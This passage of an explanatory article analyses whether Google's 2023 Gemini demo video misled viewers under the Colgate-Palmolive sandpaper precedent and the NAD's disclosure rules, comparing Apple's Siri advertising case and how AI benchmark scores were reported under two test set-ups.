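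The voice in the 2023 video also spoke unprompted, as during rock-paper-scissors. Google has worked on that too. A later version of the page *Project Astra* describes a prototype for blind and low-vision people that responds to changes in the camera's view as the camera moves. Google offered it to selected testers, with a human professional overseeing each session live.

### Whether later delivery vindicates the video

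In hindsight, one could defend the video as an accurate forecast. A little over five months after its release, reporters were playing drawing games with an assistant very like the one it showed, and by mid-2025 millions of phones could run a version. This answers one suspicion, that Google had no serious prospect of building what it advertised.

Critics were complaining about what Gemini could do in December 2023, so this doesn't answer them. Pichai had presented the video as a way to see Gemini's capabilities "in action". Endicott replied to Vinyals that what something "could look like" is not a hands-on video, and compared the film to a cinematic trailer for a game. He understood the temptation to avoid a live demonstration. Amazon had demonstrated its Echo Show 8 live earlier that year, and the slow responses had made the device look poor. But he argued that if an honest live demonstration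 makes a product look bad, people ought to know that.

The later products also ran on later models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and its successors, so they aren't evidence of how quickly the original Ultra answered or how often it lost track of the ball. A developer choosing between Gemini and GPT-4 in the week of the launch needed to know both.

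## Whether the editing was adequately disclosed

The leading American case on staged demonstrations in advertising is *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power on "tough, dry sandpaper". The cream was applied to what looked like sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean. The surface was actually plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. Colgate had a practical reason for the substitution, since real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television.

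The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the US, found two deceptions in the commercials. One was the speed of the shave, which Colgate no longer disputed by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, and the other was the hidden plexiglass. To isolate the plexiglass question, the Court assumed that Rapid Shave worked exactly as shown, and it still found the commercials deceptive. Chief Justice Warren reasoned that they made three claims: that the cream could shave sandpaper, that someone had confirmed this by experiment, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves. Because of the plexiglass, the third claim was false even if the first two were true.

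Colgate argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how the advertiser films it. Warren compared the commercials to a fake testimonial. In both, the product may be good, but the seller tells buyers they have independent evidence of that when they don't.

The Court allowed props that are not offered as evidence. A commercial could show happy actors eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream, but it would be deceptive if it also invited viewers to judge the ice cream's texture and colour for themselves. The order that the Court upheld therefore covered only tests, experiments and demonstrations that an advertiser presents as actual proof of a selling point, but that are not genuine because they use an undisclosed substitute.

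### The sandpaper test applied to the video

No court has ruled on the Gemini video, so applying this standard to it is analysis, and a judge might see the matter differently.

The video was probably a demonstration offered as proof. Unlike Colgate's announcer, Google never used the word "prove", but the Court also counted implied invitations to treat a demonstration as proof, and Google made several. Google called the video "Hands-on", its opening text described a test of Gemini, and Pichai recommended watching the model's capabilities "in action". Google's later phrase "illustrative depiction" would put the video closer to the mashed potato example, but viewers had no such label.

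Google's omission closely matches the one in the old Colgate case. Colgate used its real cream in the studio, but on a different material from the one viewers thought they saw. Google gave its real model still images and typed text, while viewers saw it respond to speech and moving pictures. Google's notices did not disclose this substitution.

The hints and solved examples in Chen's prompts are more like the 80 minutes of soaking, since both were preparation that viewers didn't see. This comparison is weaker because the FTC had evidence that the sandpaper needed soaking, whereas nobody outside Google knows which scenes would have failed without the hints and examples.

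Google's lawyers could also point out that the order concerned the substitution of a "product, article, or substance", and that replacing a spoken prompt with a typed one does not clearly fit that wording. However, the order bound only Colgate and its advertising agency. The statute behind it prohibits deceptive practices in general, and the Court stressed that the statute's terms were flexible.

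It is harder to say whether the omission mattered to the audience. In law, a misrepresentation counts if it would be a material factor in a decision to buy. The FTC does not need a survey to show this, because the Court allowed it to draw a reasonable inference from the deception itself. Gemini seemed to differ from GPT-4 largely in its live sight and speech, so a developer choosing between the two had reason to care about the omission. Chris Anderson and the developer who wrote "I was fooled" both believed the exchange was live, but neither is known to have bought anything because of it.

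### Google's best replies

Google's first reply is the making-of post, where anyone curious about the method could look it up from the first day. Nothing in the Court's opinion suggests that Colgate offered its viewers anything comparable. But viewers who suspected nothing had no reason to press "more" and find the link.

The second reply is that Google made the video for developers. This carries less weight because Google also put the video on YouTube and on Gemini's landing page, and its chief executive promoted it to the general public. The reactions showed that some developers misread it too.

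Google's third reply is that Ultra, its most capable model, was not yet on sale. If the video showed Ultra, nobody could buy the model right after watching, and the press had explained how the video was made long before anyone could. This is Google's best legal argument, because the Colgate rule depends on what induces a purchase. But it doesn't excuse the presentation, because companies advertise products before release to win customers early, and Google was due to open Gemini Pro to developers a week later.

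Google could also draw on the partial dissent in the sandpaper case. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, thought the legal test should be whether the picture on the screen is accurate, regardless of what happens in the studio. He wrote that a white towel looks grey on television, while a blue one looks white. By this reasoning, the plexiglass gave viewers a true picture if the cream could shave sandpaper that quickly. Vinyals's defence of the video is similar, in that he argued the answers were real and a developer could build the rest.

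But Harlan also assumed that viewers could buy Rapid Shave and sandpaper and repeat the experiment themselves. In December 2023 no outsider could repeat the video's conversation with Ultra, and Google published no evidence that its own staff had done so at the speed shown. The remakes with GPT-4V were visibly slower. On the public evidence, Google would have had difficulty defending the video even under Harlan's dissent.

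The FTC does not appear to have acted on the video. Mon, writing nine months after its release, mentions only a general warning from the agency that advertisers must be able to support their claims about AI and disclose material limitations. The FTC has pursued other AI advertising, including through a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service.

### The NAD inquiry

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which cannot impose fines, looked into the video as part of its routine monitoring of advertising. It announced the outcome on 12 September 2024 in BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The NAD examined whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly, which were the points on which Google's notices were weakest.

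Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, which removed it from search results, and not to post it on other channels. People could still watch it alongside the making-of post, as Google spokesperson Gareth Evans pointed out to The Verge. The NAD did not review the claims on their merits and did not find that Google misled anyone. It treats the claims as if it had recommended that Google discontinue them, but only for compliance purposes. Google said it was pleased to accept the resolution.

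As Mon quotes it, the NAD "was not concerned" that the video and the post together would mislead consumers. The published terms required no new caption or re-editing. Google had offered both the video and the explanation since the first day, but viewers would now come across them together. This suggests that the NAD saw the main problem as where the explanation was.

The solution was lenient, because a person who watches the video and then skims the post can still believe that someone spoke to Gemini. It also came nine months late, when most of the video's eventual viewers had probably already seen it.

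Seven months later, the NAD explained its rules on placement more fully in its decision *Apple Intelligence* (2025). A disclosure must be close to the claim it qualifies, easy to read, and "noticeable and unavoidable". Advertisers may have to repeat it when they repeat the claim. A sentence behind a "more" button fails this test. "Sequences shortened throughout" was at least on screen at the start, but it disclosed the wrong thing. Under these rules, a six-minute video with many separate scenes would probably have needed captions giving the real input and response time for each scene.

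Another NAD rule, that a disclosure can't contradict an advertisement's main message, is harder for Google to satisfy. If the message is that a person is talking to Gemini live, a small caption stating that no such conversation took place would contradict it. Google would have had to change the message itself, for example by introducing the film as a dramatisation. The Supreme Court was similarly strict in 1965, when Warren wrote that if an advertiser could not show a simulated demonstration truthfully on television, television was the wrong medium for it.

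### Apple's advertising of Siri

The decision about Apple concerned Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that the company announced in June 2024 and used to promote the iPhone 16. The phone went on sale that September without them. Apple released the features in stages from late October, but it did not release an upgraded Siri voice assistant that could understand what was on the screen and act across several apps. Apple's web page nevertheless listed the Siri functions under the words "Available Now".

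Apple told the National Advertising Division (NAD) it had disclosed that some features would come in later updates. Footnotes led to small print saying so at the bottom of the page, and Apple had also issued press releases and listed current features on a support page. The NAD found these disclosures inadequate. The small print was neither prominent nor near the claims, the press releases and support page were on separate pages that the claims did not link to, and the disclosures contradicted the banner. Google had done somewhat better by linking to its explanation from the video's description.

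The NAD accepted Apple's correction, a bold sentence directly beneath each Siri claim stating that the feature was in development and would come with a future software update. In April 2025, for the features that had arrived by then, the NAD recommended that Apple avoid suggesting that features are available when they are not. Apple disagreed with the findings but said it would follow the recommendations.

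The inquiry also covered whether the demonstration in a commercial called "More Personal Siri" accurately showed what Siri could do at the time. This part of the case was the closest to the Gemini video. Apple withdrew the commercial permanently, so the NAD did not rule on it. Google also gave up its demonstration before anyone decided whether it was misleading.

Apple also faced a lawsuit, which Peter Landsheft filed in federal court in California in March 2025 on behalf of people who had bought the phones. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) summary, the suit alleged that Apple's campaign "promoted features that did not yet exist". The buyers claimed they were harmed because Apple had misled them into paying a higher price, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). Apple replied that it had always promised a gradual rollout and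 had delivered nearly two dozen features, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*.

The $250 million settlement, in which Apple did not admit wrongdoing, became public in May 2026 and is not yet final. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reported in December that the court had given preliminary approval in July, that buyers had until 21 December to file claims, and that the final approval hearing would be on 24 February 2027. The baseline payment of $25 per phone could rise to $95 or fall, depending on how many people claim. Experts for the buyers estimated that they overpaid by $61.06 per phone. The Next Web noted that the settlement does not end all of Apple's legal exposure over Siri.

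Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that both sides in the case noted that there had been few consumer class actions over AI claims. It also reports numerous NAD cases and regulatory actions.

The Apple settlement is a poor guide to what Google might have owed anyone. Apple sold phones partly on the promise of features that buyers then did not receive, and the buyers' lawyers could estimate the loss in dollars. Google showed real outputs but misrepresented how they were produced, and nobody paid for the version of Gemini in the video when the video appeared.

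Apple's problem was mainly timing, and one plain sentence in the right place was enough to correct it. To disclose its editing adequately, Google would have had to tell viewers that the conversation they were watching had never happened.

### Two scores for one model

A test result from late 2026 offers an example of fuller disclosure, though for a score rather than a video. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse its earlier work.

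TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, using an adapter. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, and ARC Prize reported both results. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5 per cent with an adapter to 49.8 without one, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2. A reader who saw only the 100 per cent score would not have known that another model did better under equal conditions, much as with Google's MMLU headline in 2023.

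OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. A customer may well use the model that way, so the adapted score is not a trick. The post included a video of an earlier model playing one of the games in both set-ups side by side. In the caption, OpenAI disclosed that it had sped up the footage and identified which set-up was on which side.

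But ARC Prize routinely published the two scores together, and OpenAI did not. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gave both scores for the previous model, 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, along with the cost of each run. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9 per cent. An independent tester that exists to compare models has good reason to publish the lower score too, so its practice is not evidence that AI companies generally do so in their advertising.
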